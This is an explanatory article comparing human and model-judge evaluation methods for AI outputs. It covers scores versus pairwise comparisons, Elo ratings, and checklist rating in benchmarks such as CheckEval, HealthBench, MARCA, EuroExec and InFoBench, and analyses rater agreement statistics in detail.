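Raters can skip many pairs. Zhao and colleagues used 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs for each type of painting. In a separate check, rankings from 612 pairs had a correlation of 0.986 with rankings from all the pairs. For a larger collection, they later had a model compare each new picture with ten reference pictures, which took about 31,000 comparisons instead of 4.5 million.

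### Peering Through Preferences

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) examines whether scores and comparisons of the same chatbot responses imply the same preferences. Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, generated five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 24,600 responses on a 1-to-7 scale and separately compared 46,500 pairs. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the model's choice changed.

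People judged 500 of the pairs. Thirteen workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored the 1,000 responses one at a time, and 13 others compared the pairs. Four workers judged each item, and the main analysis combined the answers of three. Bansal and colleagues then turned the scores into preferences, counting equal scores as a tie.

The preferences from the two formats differed for 59.4% of the pairs that people judged and 58% of those that GPT-3.5 judged.

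| Result for a pair | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner, or a tie in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in only one format | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the differences involve a tie in one format and a winner in the other. But when both formats gave a winner, people favored opposite responses about a third of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement in the human column is low, with a kappa of only about 0.11.

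Different people gave the scores and the comparisons, so some of this is ordinary disagreement between raters. Bansal and colleagues measured that disagreement by checking a fourth worker's comparisons against the majority of the other three. Agreement was 62.7%, counting a tie on only one side as half an agreement. Agreement between scores and comparisons, counted the same way, is 63.1%. Combined answers from three people should be steadier than one person's, so the format may still have had an effect, but the headline figure of about 60% greatly overstates that effect. GPT-4's scores and comparisons differed in 50% of cases, so the disagreement wasn't limited to people or to GPT-3.5.

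Bansal and colleagues also had people score two responses while looking at both. In 58% of pairs, the preferences based on these scores differed from those based on scores given to each response separately. The researchers suggest that people pay attention to different qualities when they see two responses together, but random differences between raters could produce much the same result.

It isn't clear which responses each format favors. According to the abstract, people scored dense responses higher but preferred accurate ones when comparing. The study's most detailed example shows the opposite. The task set a long list of rules for writing a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, and neither response followed them all. Two of three people preferred the denser response, and one called the other response "kind of boring in comparison". But the people who scored the denser response gave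 it a 2 for breaking the rules, and the other response got a 4.

Length made no difference on average, as preferred and rejected responses in comparisons both averaged 49.5 words. The clearest pattern was more disagreement between the two formats when the scores were close. People's scores differed by an average of 1.58 points when both formats had the same winner and 1.28 when the winners were opposite.

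### How the evaluation format changed the result

Bansal and colleagues next trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores, using regression, and another on its comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry loss. They generated 64 responses with Alpaca to each of 553 new instructions and used each reward model to select the one with the highest reward. People then judged the selected responses against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points selecting responses this way added to Alpaca's win rate.

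| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compared | Gain when people scored |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |

Training on comparisons seemed about twice as useful as training on scores when people evaluated the responses by comparing them, but the advantage disappeared when people scored the responses instead. Training on scores then came out 0.7 points ahead, which means little with 553 instructions.

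The reversal was clearer when GPT-3.5 was the judge. In a repeat with smaller reward models, the one trained on scores led 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5 scored the responses, and the one trained on comparisons led 47.3% to 43.9% when GPT-3.5 compared them. However, GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training data, so each reward model had an advantage when GPT-3.5 judged in the format that model was trained on.

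Alpaca-7B and GPT-3.5 are far weaker than current models, and later work covers only parts of the original experiment. *The Format is the Filter* used scores and comparisons from a DeepSeek model to select training examples, and trained 66 small models. Training on selected examples worked better than training on random ones, but no format consistently beat another. The study could easily have missed differences smaller than three to five percentage points. It also judged the final models only by comparison, so it doesn't test whether models trained on scores do better when judges score them.

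In Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset, raters' preferences closely matched their own scores, which suggests that scores and pairwise judgments conflict less when the same people give both in one sitting.

### Mean scores, win rates and Elo ratings

Scores and comparisons can rank finished models differently even if every judgment is correct. Suppose two models answer three prompts:

| Prompt | Model A's score | Model B's score | Better response |
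|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | B |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | B |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | A |
| Summary | Mean 3.3 | Mean 3.0 | B wins 67% |

The mean measures how good a model's responses are on average, assuming equal steps between scores, while the win rate measures how often one model's response beats the other's. Model B may be the better choice for recipe ideas, where a user can ignore a bad answer. But if the third prompt is about a medicine dose, Model B's score of 1 could matter more than its two wins.

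A win rate doesn't measure the size of each win. If model B's last score rose from 1 to 3, its mean would rise to 3.7 and overtake model A's, but it would still win two prompts out of three. Neither the mean nor the win rate directly shows the share of very low scores, so a developer worried about rare, serious failures should report that share too.

A win rate also depends on the opponent. Developers can compare every model with the same reference model, as Bansal and colleagues did with DaVinci-003, or compute ratings from votes on many different pairs. Elo ratings, which come from chess, relate the ratings of two models to the chance that A wins:

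P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Elo ratings use the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, where a 67% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 120 points. The ratings adjust for the opponent's strength. A model that wins 60% of its votes against an opponent rated 1000 is rated about 1070, while one that wins half its votes against an opponent rated 1200 is also rated 1200.

An Elo rating estimates how likely a model is to beat the others in the pool. Like a Bradley-Terry reward, it doesn't show whether any of them is good. It can also reward style. When Tripathi and colleagues made the responses of three low-ranked models more assertive, the models climbed considerably in Elo ratings based on a model judge's comparisons but moved less in ratings based on the same judge's scores.

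These rankings now matter commercially. According to Lambert, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within roughly eight months of starting to sell model testing to companies.

### Combining the formats

Zhao and colleagues chose paintings whose scores the experts largely agreed on as fixed points on the 1-to-5 scale, then used pairwise comparisons to place the other paintings between them. Two ranking methods gave final scores that differed by an average of 0.157 points with these fixed points and 0.282 points without them.

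*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) combines thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with comparisons and uses the results so far to choose what to collect next. The method accounts for differences in cost and accuracy, so a developer can use cheap ratings where they are good enough and save comparisons for cases that need them.

Raters can also see several responses together and score each one. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with professional translators, who judged Japanese translations by nine machine systems and a person. The raters saw one to four translations on the screen at a time, marked the errors in each and scored it from 0 to 100.

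| Translations shown | Seconds per passage | Average difference between raters | Average difference when a rater repeated a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations together, which cut the time by 31% and made raters agree more with each other, though it didn't make individual raters more consistent. The gap between the best and worst average scores also shrank, from 22 points to 19, which may explain some of the better agreement. Raters marked fewer errors per passage, 1.5 instead of 1.9, although one argument for showing translations together is that seeing an error in one helps people notice it in another.

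Scores collected side by side aren't fully absolute. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered a score by about 0.5 points on average, which is negligible if translations are grouped at random. The layout seems to have mattered more. Across all ten sources of translations, the average score was 72.9 when raters saw one translation at a time and between 76.8 and 79.7 when they saw several, so it would be unwise to mix scores from different layouts.

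*SAM Audio* (2025), which introduces a model for isolating sounds in recordings, reports a similar trade-off. Its raters scored two outputs side by side and then chose between them. Compared with scoring one output at a time, side-by-side judgment reduced the uncertainty about the difference between two models by up to about 20%. However, the combined task took two minutes per item, compared with one minute for a plain comparison, and an output still scored lower when it appeared next to a better one.

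Seeing two responses together may help most when raters also have to identify specific faults. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same professional translators judge each translation in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and choosing the better of two. The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how much the raters agreed on which translation was better.

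| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Mark errors, one at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Mark errors, side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Choose the better one | 0.238 | 0.240 |

All the values are low, partly because the researchers deliberately chose systems of similar quality. Having raters only pick a winner barely improved agreement, though it cost about a third less than having them mark errors one translation at a time. Marking errors side by side improved agreement more, especially for German. Raters also treated the two systems more consistently. When both Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, raters marked it in both 67.5% of the time, up from 26.8% when they saw one translation at a time. Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors makes the decision less ambiguous, whereas raters who only pick a winner have to weigh accuracy, style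 and everything else at once.

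## How checklist rating works

Checklist rating replaces one broad question, such as "How good is this response, from 1 to 5?", with several narrow yes-or-no questions. Two raters who disagree about what deserves a 4 can still agree on whether a response to a cooking question gives a cooking time. The "no" answers also show what a low-scoring response was missing.

*CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from grammar. Raters have a clear question to answer when asked whether every word in a sentence is spelled correctly, but not when asked how well the sentence follows standard grammar, because each rater has to decide how much each mistake matters.

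Attribute scores and checklist results can differ widely for the same response. In one example from EuroExec, a model wrote a memo on whether a German grocery chain should expand into Italy. One expert gave the memo an average of 4.2 on the five scored attributes, and another gave it 1.8. On the checklist of eight requirements, the first expert gave it 2 points and the second 1.5, so the memo impressed the first expert despite leaving out most of what the question's author wanted. This is a single case, and the totals don't show whether the experts credited the same requirements. But *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) also found that narrow items about a specific medical case were more reproducible than several broad ratings.

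### Who writes the items

The person who wrote the prompt is an obvious choice to write the checklist, since they know what they wanted. In EuroExec, the experts who wrote the questions also wrote the requirements. For 33 of the questions, they wrote an ideal response too, which other experts graded without knowing who had written it. These responses met 94.9% of the requirements, compared with 54.8% for the best model, but the experts who wrote them had a large advantage because they had also written the checklists.

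A model can also write the items. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reproduces a prompt for this purpose by Cook and colleagues, which other researchers have reused. It asks for precise questions that cover everything clearly relevant to the request, usually between two and eight of them. Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, a software library for making and scoring checklists, distinguish five methods:

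| Method | What the model works from | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The prompt, sometimes with a model answer | One per prompt |
| Contrastive | Better and worse responses to the prompt | One per prompt |
| Inductive | Comments from reviewers or users | Shared |
| Deductive | General criteria defined by experts | Shared |
| Interactive | Notes from people and models thinking aloud as they rate | Shared |

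None of these methods is clearly best. Zhou and Tan tried the first two on 100 pairs of responses. The better response scored higher in 75 pairs with direct checklists and in 70 with contrastive ones, a difference too small to favor either method. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of instructing a model to write checklists. The best one depended on the task and on which model then used the checklist.

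People and models can also share the work. Lee and colleagues had people choose the topics and write the first questions, then had a model add more. For EuroExec, Arnal and colleagues had people write all the items and used models only to check the questions and checklists for problems.

### One checklist or many

Using one checklist for all prompts takes less work than writing one for each, and its scores mean roughly the same thing for every prompt. But its items have to be general. "Is the answer correct?" suits any factual question, but the rater has to know the answer. A checklist for one prompt can include a more specific item, such as whether the response gives Mount Everest's height as 8,849 meters, an example from Furuhashi and colleagues. Anyone who can read the response can check that. The writer of the checklist has to know the answer instead, and if they get it wrong, every correct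 response loses a point.

Scores from checklists for single prompts also depend on how demanding the writers were. Arnal and colleagues required writers to revise each question or its checklist until a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60% of the items on average. This took about 30 attempts per question. The leading model's average of 61.9% on the full test can be used to compare it with the other models, but it doesn't measure how much of an executive's job the model can do.

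### What makes an item usable

*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) gives a model four rules for writing items. Each item must have a yes-or-no answer, test exactly one thing, not repeat another item, and fit the particular conversation. "Is the response accurate and complete?" breaks the second rule, because neither answer fits a response that is accurate but incomplete. Experts break this rule too. The first item on the grocery checklist tests both whether the response makes a clear recommendation and whether it gives reasons to reject the other options.

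The rater must be able to find the answer to each checklist question in the response. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), two groups of physicians answered up to 30 questions about each response from a medical chatbot. The cases with the most disagreement often involved plausible responses that only implied something the checklist asked for, such as a follow-up plan or when to seek emergency care. Asking whether the response "states" the plan can prevent some of these disagreements.

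Items also have to match the request. One rejected EuroExec question was about a taco chain that wanted the same menu in all its restaurants, but its checklist rewarded regional solutions. Another question revealed much of what its checklist required. A third had items so easy that a model met 96% of them on average. An item that every response meets doesn't help distinguish good responses from bad ones.

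Most checklists word every item so that "yes" means success, which lets a program count the yeses. This can produce awkward questions. One of Lee and colleagues' checklists asks, "Are there no major grammatical errors?", which a hurried rater could easily answer the wrong way round.

### Answering the items

Some checklists allow answers other than yes and no. Furuhashi and colleagues let model judges answer "not applicable" and skip the item. For example, a question about whether the response explains its code makes no sense if the user didn't ask for code. The total should exclude skipped items, or the response loses points for something irrelevant.

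EuroExec's experts could mark an item as partly met, for half a point. This is fairer to a response that names three risks but explains how to handle only two. However, it turns each item into a three-point scale, so raters again have to decide where one score ends and the next begins. Splitting the item in two would often avoid this problem.

A model judge can answer the questions together or one at a time. Asking them separately costs more, but it might prevent the kind of halo effect that Hosking and colleagues found in people, where a bad answer on one item influences the others. Lee and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between the two methods in a small trial, so they asked several questions at once.

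### Turning answers into a score

The simplest score is the fraction of items that the response meets. If some items matter more than others, the writer can give each one a weight:

weighted score = total weight of the items met / total weight of all items

Suppose a user asks for a short email declining a meeting. Response A thanks the organizer for the invitation to Tuesday's budget meeting and suggests talking on Thursday, but never says the writer won't attend. Response B declines clearly and suggests Thursday, but doesn't name the meeting or thank anyone.

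| Item | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it say that the writer won't attend? | 3 | No | Yes |
| Does it suggest another time? | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Does it name the meeting? | 1 | Yes | No |
| Does it thank the organizer? | 1 | Yes | No |
| Is it under 100 words? | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Unweighted score | | 4/5 = 0.8 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Weighted score | | 5/8 = 0.625 | 6/8 = 0.75 |

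Adding weights changes the winner from response A to response B, although the checklist answers stay the same. B leads whenever the first item weighs more than the two items B missed combined. Choosing the weights is therefore a judgment of quality. A checklist still requires this judgment, but other people can see the weights and object to them.

An unweighted checklist still involves a choice about how much each quality counts, because all items count equally and a quality covered by more items counts for more. If the writer replaced "Does it thank the organizer?" with separate questions about thanks, an apology and a friendly greeting, politeness would make up three of the seven items.

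A third option is to make an item compulsory, so that a response that fails it scores 0 regardless of the other items. If declining the meeting is compulsory, response A scores 0. EuroExec's rule for a "solved" question is weaker. It sets a minimum for the whole checklist and for the average attribute score, so a response can pass while missing the most important item.

When checklists differ in length, developers can combine scores across prompts in two ways. They can average the fraction of items met on each prompt, which weights all prompts equally, or divide the total items met by the total number of items, which gives more weight to prompts with long checklists. Suppose a model meets 2 of 2 items on one prompt and 4 of 10 on another. The first method gives 70%, and the second gives 50%, or 6 of 12 items. Zhou and Tan's software reports both figures.

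### CheckEval

Lee and colleagues designed CheckEval for language models that rate summaries and chatbot replies. It takes general qualities such as fluency, which researchers usually score from 1 to 5, and turns each into a shared checklist in three steps.

First, people divide the quality being rated into parts. For fluency in summaries, these are formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. Lee and colleagues tried leaving this step to a model, but it tended to confuse qualities, such as fluency and coherence.

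People then write a few questions, and GPT-4o adds more. From a question about spelling, for example, it adds one that approaches the topic from another angle, such as whether all sentences are complete, and a more specific one about the spelling of names. GPT-4o also removes questions that repeat one another, that belong to a different quality, or for which "yes" doesn't mean the text is better. For summaries, people wrote 15 questions, GPT-4o expanded the list to 122, and filtering left 113, with 23 to 35 for each of four qualities.

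In the last step, a model judge answers the questions, and the score for each quality is the fraction of yeses.

Lee and colleagues compared CheckEval with G-Eval, a popular method in which a model judge gives a numerical score for each quality. They tested both methods with twelve language models as judges and measured how much the judges agreed. The table shows this agreement for the summaries, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

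| Model judges | G-Eval scores | CheckEval |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Three large open models | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Three medium open models | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Three small open models | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Three GPT models | 0.08 | 0.56 |

The improvement is large, but CheckEval's figures appear to measure agreement on single questions, while G-Eval's measure agreement on whole scores. Lee and colleagues partly tested whether the scoring format explains the gap by converting G-Eval's scores to "high" or "low". Alpha for the large models rose from 0.05 to 0.32, still less than half of CheckEval's 0.67. Even with a checklist, the small models agreed much less than the others, so a judge needs some ability to answer the questions reliably.

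The judges' agreement with human ratings improved much less than their agreement with one another. Averaged over the twelve judges, the rank correlation with people's scores for the summaries rose from 0.40 to 0.48. A checklist can help judges agree on the answers to its questions, but those questions may still leave out some of what people care about.

In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a user is chatting about a concert so bad that four people sued the band. The chatbot replies that it thinks it has heard about this and that "it was really cool". On the naturalness checklist, seven of the eight answers for this reply are "yes", which gives a score of 0.88. That is close to the human rating, since people gave the reply full marks for naturalness. But the checklist has no question about whether it makes sense to call the concert cool.

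Lee and colleagues also had three people with graduate-level training answer the relevance questions for 100 summaries. Their answers had a kappa of 0.53. The method is laborious for people, who would have to answer 113 questions per summary to cover all four qualities, instead of giving four scores.

CheckEval counts every question equally. Lee and colleagues also tried learning weights from human scores for a fifth of the summaries. The weights raised the average rank correlation with human scores for two of the twelve judges and lowered it, mostly slightly, for the other ten. Weights probably matter less here than in the email example, because each checklist has many overlapping questions and no single one decides the result.

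The method has trouble telling very poor texts apart, because they can fail nearly every question and end up with almost the same score. Long texts are difficult too. If the first half of an essay is coherent and the second half isn't, neither "yes" nor "no" is a good answer to whether it is coherent.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well chatbots answer questions about health. It has 5,000 conversations, each with its own checklist, which OpenAI calls a rubric. The project involved 262 physicians from 60 countries. The checklists contain 48,562 criteria in total, and each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty, according to the news site TechRound.

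*Inspect Evals' HealthBench*, a guide to an open-source version of the test, explains the scoring with an example. A woman with type 2 diabetes is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles and of low blood sugar. The guide gives these criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | 5 |
| Explains how to monitor safety | 7 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 |
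| Recommends asking a professional about the dose | 4 |
| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Gives an overly technical explanation | −2 |

The score is the sum of the points for every criterion the response meets, including the negative ones, divided by the positive points available (22 here). A response that meets the first four criteria and has neither fault gets 22/22, or 1. If it also invents a fact, it gets 14/22, or 0.64. A response that meets only the criterion for inventing a fact gets −8/22, or −0.36. Single conversations can have negative scores, but the average for the whole test can't go below 0.

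Penalties separate a harmful response from one that only leaves something out. The alternative is to reword each fault so that avoiding it earns points, as *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* does. This keeps "yes" as the good answer, but it changes the scores. If "invents nothing" is worth 8 points and "isn't overly technical" is worth 2, the maximum score is 32. The response with the invented fact now gets 24/32, or 0.75, and a blank response gets 10/32, or 0.31, for avoiding both faults.

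Many HealthBench criteria describe something a response shouldn't contain. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench checklists to grade 3,474 of the AI-written overviews that Google shows above its search results, and about 30% of the criteria were of this kind. The typical overview had 12 criteria, but the number ranged from 2 to 48.

The criteria also fall into five groups, so developers can see where a model loses points. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria, accuracy for 33%, awareness of context for 16%, communication for 8% and following instructions for 4%. In OpenAI's tests, physicians who wrote responses without AI scored 0.13, slightly less than the 0.16 of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. The physicians probably wrote short answers and lost points for what they left out, rather than for giving worse medical advice.

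A model judge, GPT-4.1, decides whether a response meets each criterion. The choice of judge can affect the scores. When Inspect Evals used the smaller GPT-4o mini instead, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.22, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.32.

To check the judge, OpenAI had physicians grade responses on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, then compared their answers with the judge's using macro F1. The F1 for "met" combines the share of the judge's "met" answers that were correct with the share of the physicians' "met" answers that the judge matched. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met". Physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right that often, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 and agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

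*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed the physicians' 60,896 grades. Differences in how readily physicians answered "met" explained only 2.4% of the variation, so strict and lenient raters were a minor problem. Physicians still disagreed in 22.5% of cases, even though usually only two graded each one. Most of the variation, 81.8%, depended on the particular case or was random, rather than coming from the physician or the criterion alone.

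Ambiguous conversations or missing information more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer conversations might therefore help physicians agree, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

### MARCA

*MARCA* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find information on the web and put it together without leaving anything out. It has 52 manually written questions, each in English and Portuguese. One asks for a report on the film winners at the 82nd Golden Globes. Its checklist has 14 items, such as whether the report names *The Brutalist* as the best film drama.

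Some questions have answers that change over time, such as a researcher's citation count on Google Scholar. For these, a program looks up the current number and puts it in the checklist just before the test.

GPT-4.1 reads the question, the response and the checklist, and decides whether the response satisfies each item. It gives a short reason for each decision so that a person can check it. The score is the unweighted fraction of items satisfied. Each model answers every question three times, and Almeida and colleagues report the average score and how much the scores varied between runs.

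Most of the 14 models scored higher when they could hand parts of a question to other copies of a model. With this help, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in English, 0.897, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, 0.317. Without it, they scored 0.885 and 0.260. Because each checklist item covers a fact, a developer can see which winners a model missed.

The scoring has no penalties, so a response can add false claims without losing points unless an item covers them. A report that listed all the film winners along with several made-up awards could still get full marks. Almeida and colleagues also don't compare GPT-4.1's decisions with people's. The judge may well be more accurate here than on HealthBench, because checking for a film title is easier than judging medical advice.

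Small differences between models are also uncertain. The reported variation measures how much a score changes when a model answers the same questions again, but not how much it would change with different questions. Arnal and colleagues needed about 100 questions to separate neighboring models, nearly twice as many as MARCA has. Most of the researchers who made MARCA work at Maritaca AI, whose models are among the 14 models compared, although they didn't come first.

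## Whether checklists are more reliable than scores

A rating method is reliable if different people who apply it to the same response get the same result. In each of two studies, the same people judged the same written responses with checklists and with 1-to-5 scores. They agreed with each other more when they used checklists, but the difference was much larger in one study.

### EuroExec

For EuroExec, published in August 2026, Arnal and colleagues had two experts independently grade every response with 1-to-5 scores, a checklist and a ranking. The 47 experts, who specialized in finance, marketing, business or product management, graded responses to questions in their own field without knowing which of the six models had written them. The five scores were for domain knowledge, fit with local rules and customs, reasoning, communication and practicality.

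Experts agreed with each other slightly more when they used checklists than when they used scores or rankings. Kendall's tau between two experts was 0.43 for checklists, 0.35 for scores and 0.34 for rankings. Ignoring ties, this means that of the 15 pairs that six responses make, two experts put about 10.7 in the same order with checklists and 10.1 with scores or rankings. Grading the six responses to one question took about five hours, and the whole project took more than 4,000 hours.

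Checklists have a modest advantage of a little over half a pair per question. Arnal and colleagues give no margin of error for these figures. If they averaged tau over the 413 questions, chance would typically move each average by about 0.02, so a gap of 0.08 is probably real. But each expert graded about 18 questions, so a few unusual experts could have affected the result more than this estimate accounts for.

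The gap is wider when measured by the correlation between two experts' results across all responses, which was 0.52 for checklists and 0.29 for scores. But this measure favors checklists, because some lists are harder than others. When a list is hard, both experts give low totals to all six responses, which raises the correlation even if they disagree about which response is best. Tau avoids this problem if it compares only responses to the same question.

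Differences in how strictly experts grade also lower the correlation for scores, though this seems to have been a minor problem here. Most experts' average scores were between 3.5 and 4.0, and the ten strictest and ten most lenient experts ranked the models in nearly the same order. On single checklist items, one expert rarely marked "met" when the other marked "missed". Much of the disagreement involved "partly met".

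The rankings were no more consistent than the scores, unlike in Zhao and colleagues' study of paintings, where comparing worked better than scoring. Ranking six long reports may be harder than comparing two pictures.

All five authors work for Sovrano AI, which recruited the experts. But none of the six models is Sovrano's, and the paper's main claims are about the models and the value of human grading, so the authors had little reason to favor one form over another.

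### Telling experts from models

A useful rating method should also separate better work from worse, and the 33 questions with expert-written answers make it possible to test this. The paper's main table puts the experts' results next to the models' results on all 413 questions, which isn't a fair comparison because the 33 questions were harder for the models. Fable 5 met 61.9% of the checklist items overall but only 54.8% on the 33 questions. An appendix gives everyone's results on the same 33:

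| Measure | Experts | Best model (Fable 5) | Weakest model (Mistral Large) | Experts' lead ÷ gap between the two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist items met | 94.9% | 54.8% | 36.9% | 2.2 |
| Average score | 4.33 | 4.04 | 3.05 | 0.3 |
| Average rank out of 7 | 1.76 | 2.80 | 5.67 | 0.4 |

The experts did slightly better than Fable 5 on the scores, but on the checklists their lead was more than twice the gap between the best and worst models.

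The checklists probably exaggerate the lead, because the experts who wrote the answers also wrote the checklists and made sure that a model would miss many of the items. The rankings don't depend directly on the checklists, and they clearly favor the experts, whose answers came first 74% of the time, compared with 9% for Fable 5. But rankings don't measure the size of the lead, so they can't settle whether the scores or the checklists are closer to the truth. A fairer test would have one expert write the checklist and another write the answer.

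### InFoBench

The second direct comparison is in *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), which tests how well chatbots follow instructions. It has 500 instructions and 2,250 yes-or-no questions. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, followed by a two-sentence summary. Its eight questions include whether there are exactly ten reviews and whether each is one sentence long. A single two-sentence review makes the answer to the latter "no".

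Three specialists in language technology judged the responses of five models to 50 of the instructions. They first scored each response from 1 to 5, using a written description of each score, and then answered the checklist. The researchers converted the scores and the checklist answers each into a verdict on every pair of responses (one is better, the other is better, or they are equal) and measured agreement among the specialists with Fleiss' kappa.

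| Instructions | Scores | Checklists |
|---|---|---|
| 25 easy ones | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| 25 hard ones | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| All 50 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

Checklists nearly doubled the kappa, a measure of agreement between raters. The figures from Qin and colleagues show a bigger gain for the easy instructions than for the hard ones, although they write that the advantage was clearest for the hard ones.

The order of the two tasks may explain some of the gain. The specialists always scored first, so that the checklist wouldn't influence their scores. They were therefore reading every response for the second time when they used the checklist, and the second reading alone could have raised agreement. Reversing the order for half of the responses would have tested this.

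Ties may also account for some of the agreement. The easy instructions average fewer than three questions each, so two decent responses can both get full marks. Specialists who agree on such a tie count as agreeing, although they haven't shown which response is better. Qin and colleagues don't report how many verdicts were ties.

The gain is much larger than in EuroExec, probably for two reasons. First, counting hotel reviews takes less judgment than deciding whether a memo "balances economic and social factors", an item on EuroExec's grocery checklist. Second, InFoBench compared its checklist with a single overall score, while EuroExec used the average of five scores, and averaging cancels some of the random error. Part of a checklist's advantage may therefore come from asking several questions instead of one, whatever the format of the answers.

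### The claim of 89% agreement

*SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training reward models for video, makes a much stronger case for yes-or-no questions by comparing two earlier projects. It reports that people who answered checklists in one project agreed about 89% of the time, while people who used a rating scale in the other had a Fleiss' kappa below 0.1. It attributes the low kappa to unclear boundaries between neighboring scores.

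The low figure comes from He, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *VideoScore*, who hired 20 people to rate AI-generated videos on five aspects. The raters used a three-point scale of bad, average and good. The researchers added a fourth point later, for videos that deserved more than "good". Before the main work, they measured agreement in two trials. In the first, with 30 videos, kappa was between 0.27 and 0.49. The claim refers to the second, with 100 videos:

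| Aspect | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 78.7% | 0.09 |
| Consistency over time | 69.9% | 0.56 |
| Amount of movement | 91.3% | 0.57 |
| Match with the prompt | 57.0% | 0.13 |
| Factual consistency | 72.7% | −0.09 |

Kappa was below 0.1 for only two of the five aspects, and raters gave the same score more than 70% of the time on both. For visual quality, the kappa and agreement rate imply that chance alone would have produced about 77% agreement, as happens when nearly nine in ten scores are the same. Kappa was therefore low because scores hardly differed between the videos in this trial, not because raters constantly disagreed.

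The high figure comes from *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), in which trained annotators judged 48,000 images and 33,000 videos. It is raw agreement, with no correction for chance. Raw agreement of 89% would give a kappa of only about 0.39 if 90% of the answers were "yes", compared with 0.78 if the answers were evenly split. *VisionReward* doesn't report kappa, but it does report that annotators rated most images and videos as ordinary and seldom chose the extremes, which makes lopsided answers likely for questions such as "Is the image very clear?"

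The answers also come from a rating scale. For most aspects, annotators picked one of several graded options, and the researchers converted each choice into yes-or-no answers. Clarity has five options: very clear, clear, ordinary, blurry and completely blurry. Suppose one annotator calls an image clear and another calls it ordinary:

| Choice | Very clear? | Clear? | Not blurry? | Not completely blurry? |
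|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The annotators chose different options, but three of their four yes-or-no answers match. If two people chose the same option 57% of the time and were otherwise one step apart, 89% of their yes-or-no answers would match. Most researchers would consider 57% exact agreement on a five-point scale unremarkable.

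Agreement on single items also overstates agreement on whole responses, because errors on different items add up. Qin and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to answer the InFoBench checklists and compared their majority answers with the specialists' answers. The workers matched the specialists on 84% of the items. When the researchers used these answers to decide which of two responses was better, the workers agreed with the specialists 51.6% of the time and favored the response the specialists judged worse 13.7% of the time.

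### Other evidence on yes-or-no labels

Lian and colleagues also ran their own test, which is better evidence than the figures they cite. Five people gave single videos a pass or fail and also compared videos in pairs. Kappa was 0.49 for the pass-or-fail labels and 0.35 for the comparisons. Raw agreement was 77% and 55% respectively, but part of that gap arises because two people are more likely to match by luck when they have fewer answers to choose from. The test shows that a simple verdict can be more consistent than a comparison, but it included neither 1-to-5 scores nor checklists.

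*VideoWeaver* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that produce long videos by planning, generating and joining many clips. Three people labeled 200 cases yes or no on criteria such as whether the agent made a plan and whether characters looked the same from clip to clip. All three agreed 67% of the time.

The 67% is not directly comparable with the 89%, because unanimity among three people is harder to reach than agreement between two. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, one of the three possible pairs still agrees. Average agreement between two people was therefore 67% plus a third of the remaining 33%, or 78%, almost the same as in Lian and colleagues' test. Agreement of 78% corresponds to a kappa of 0.56 if the labels were evenly split and about 0.31 if 80% of them were "yes".

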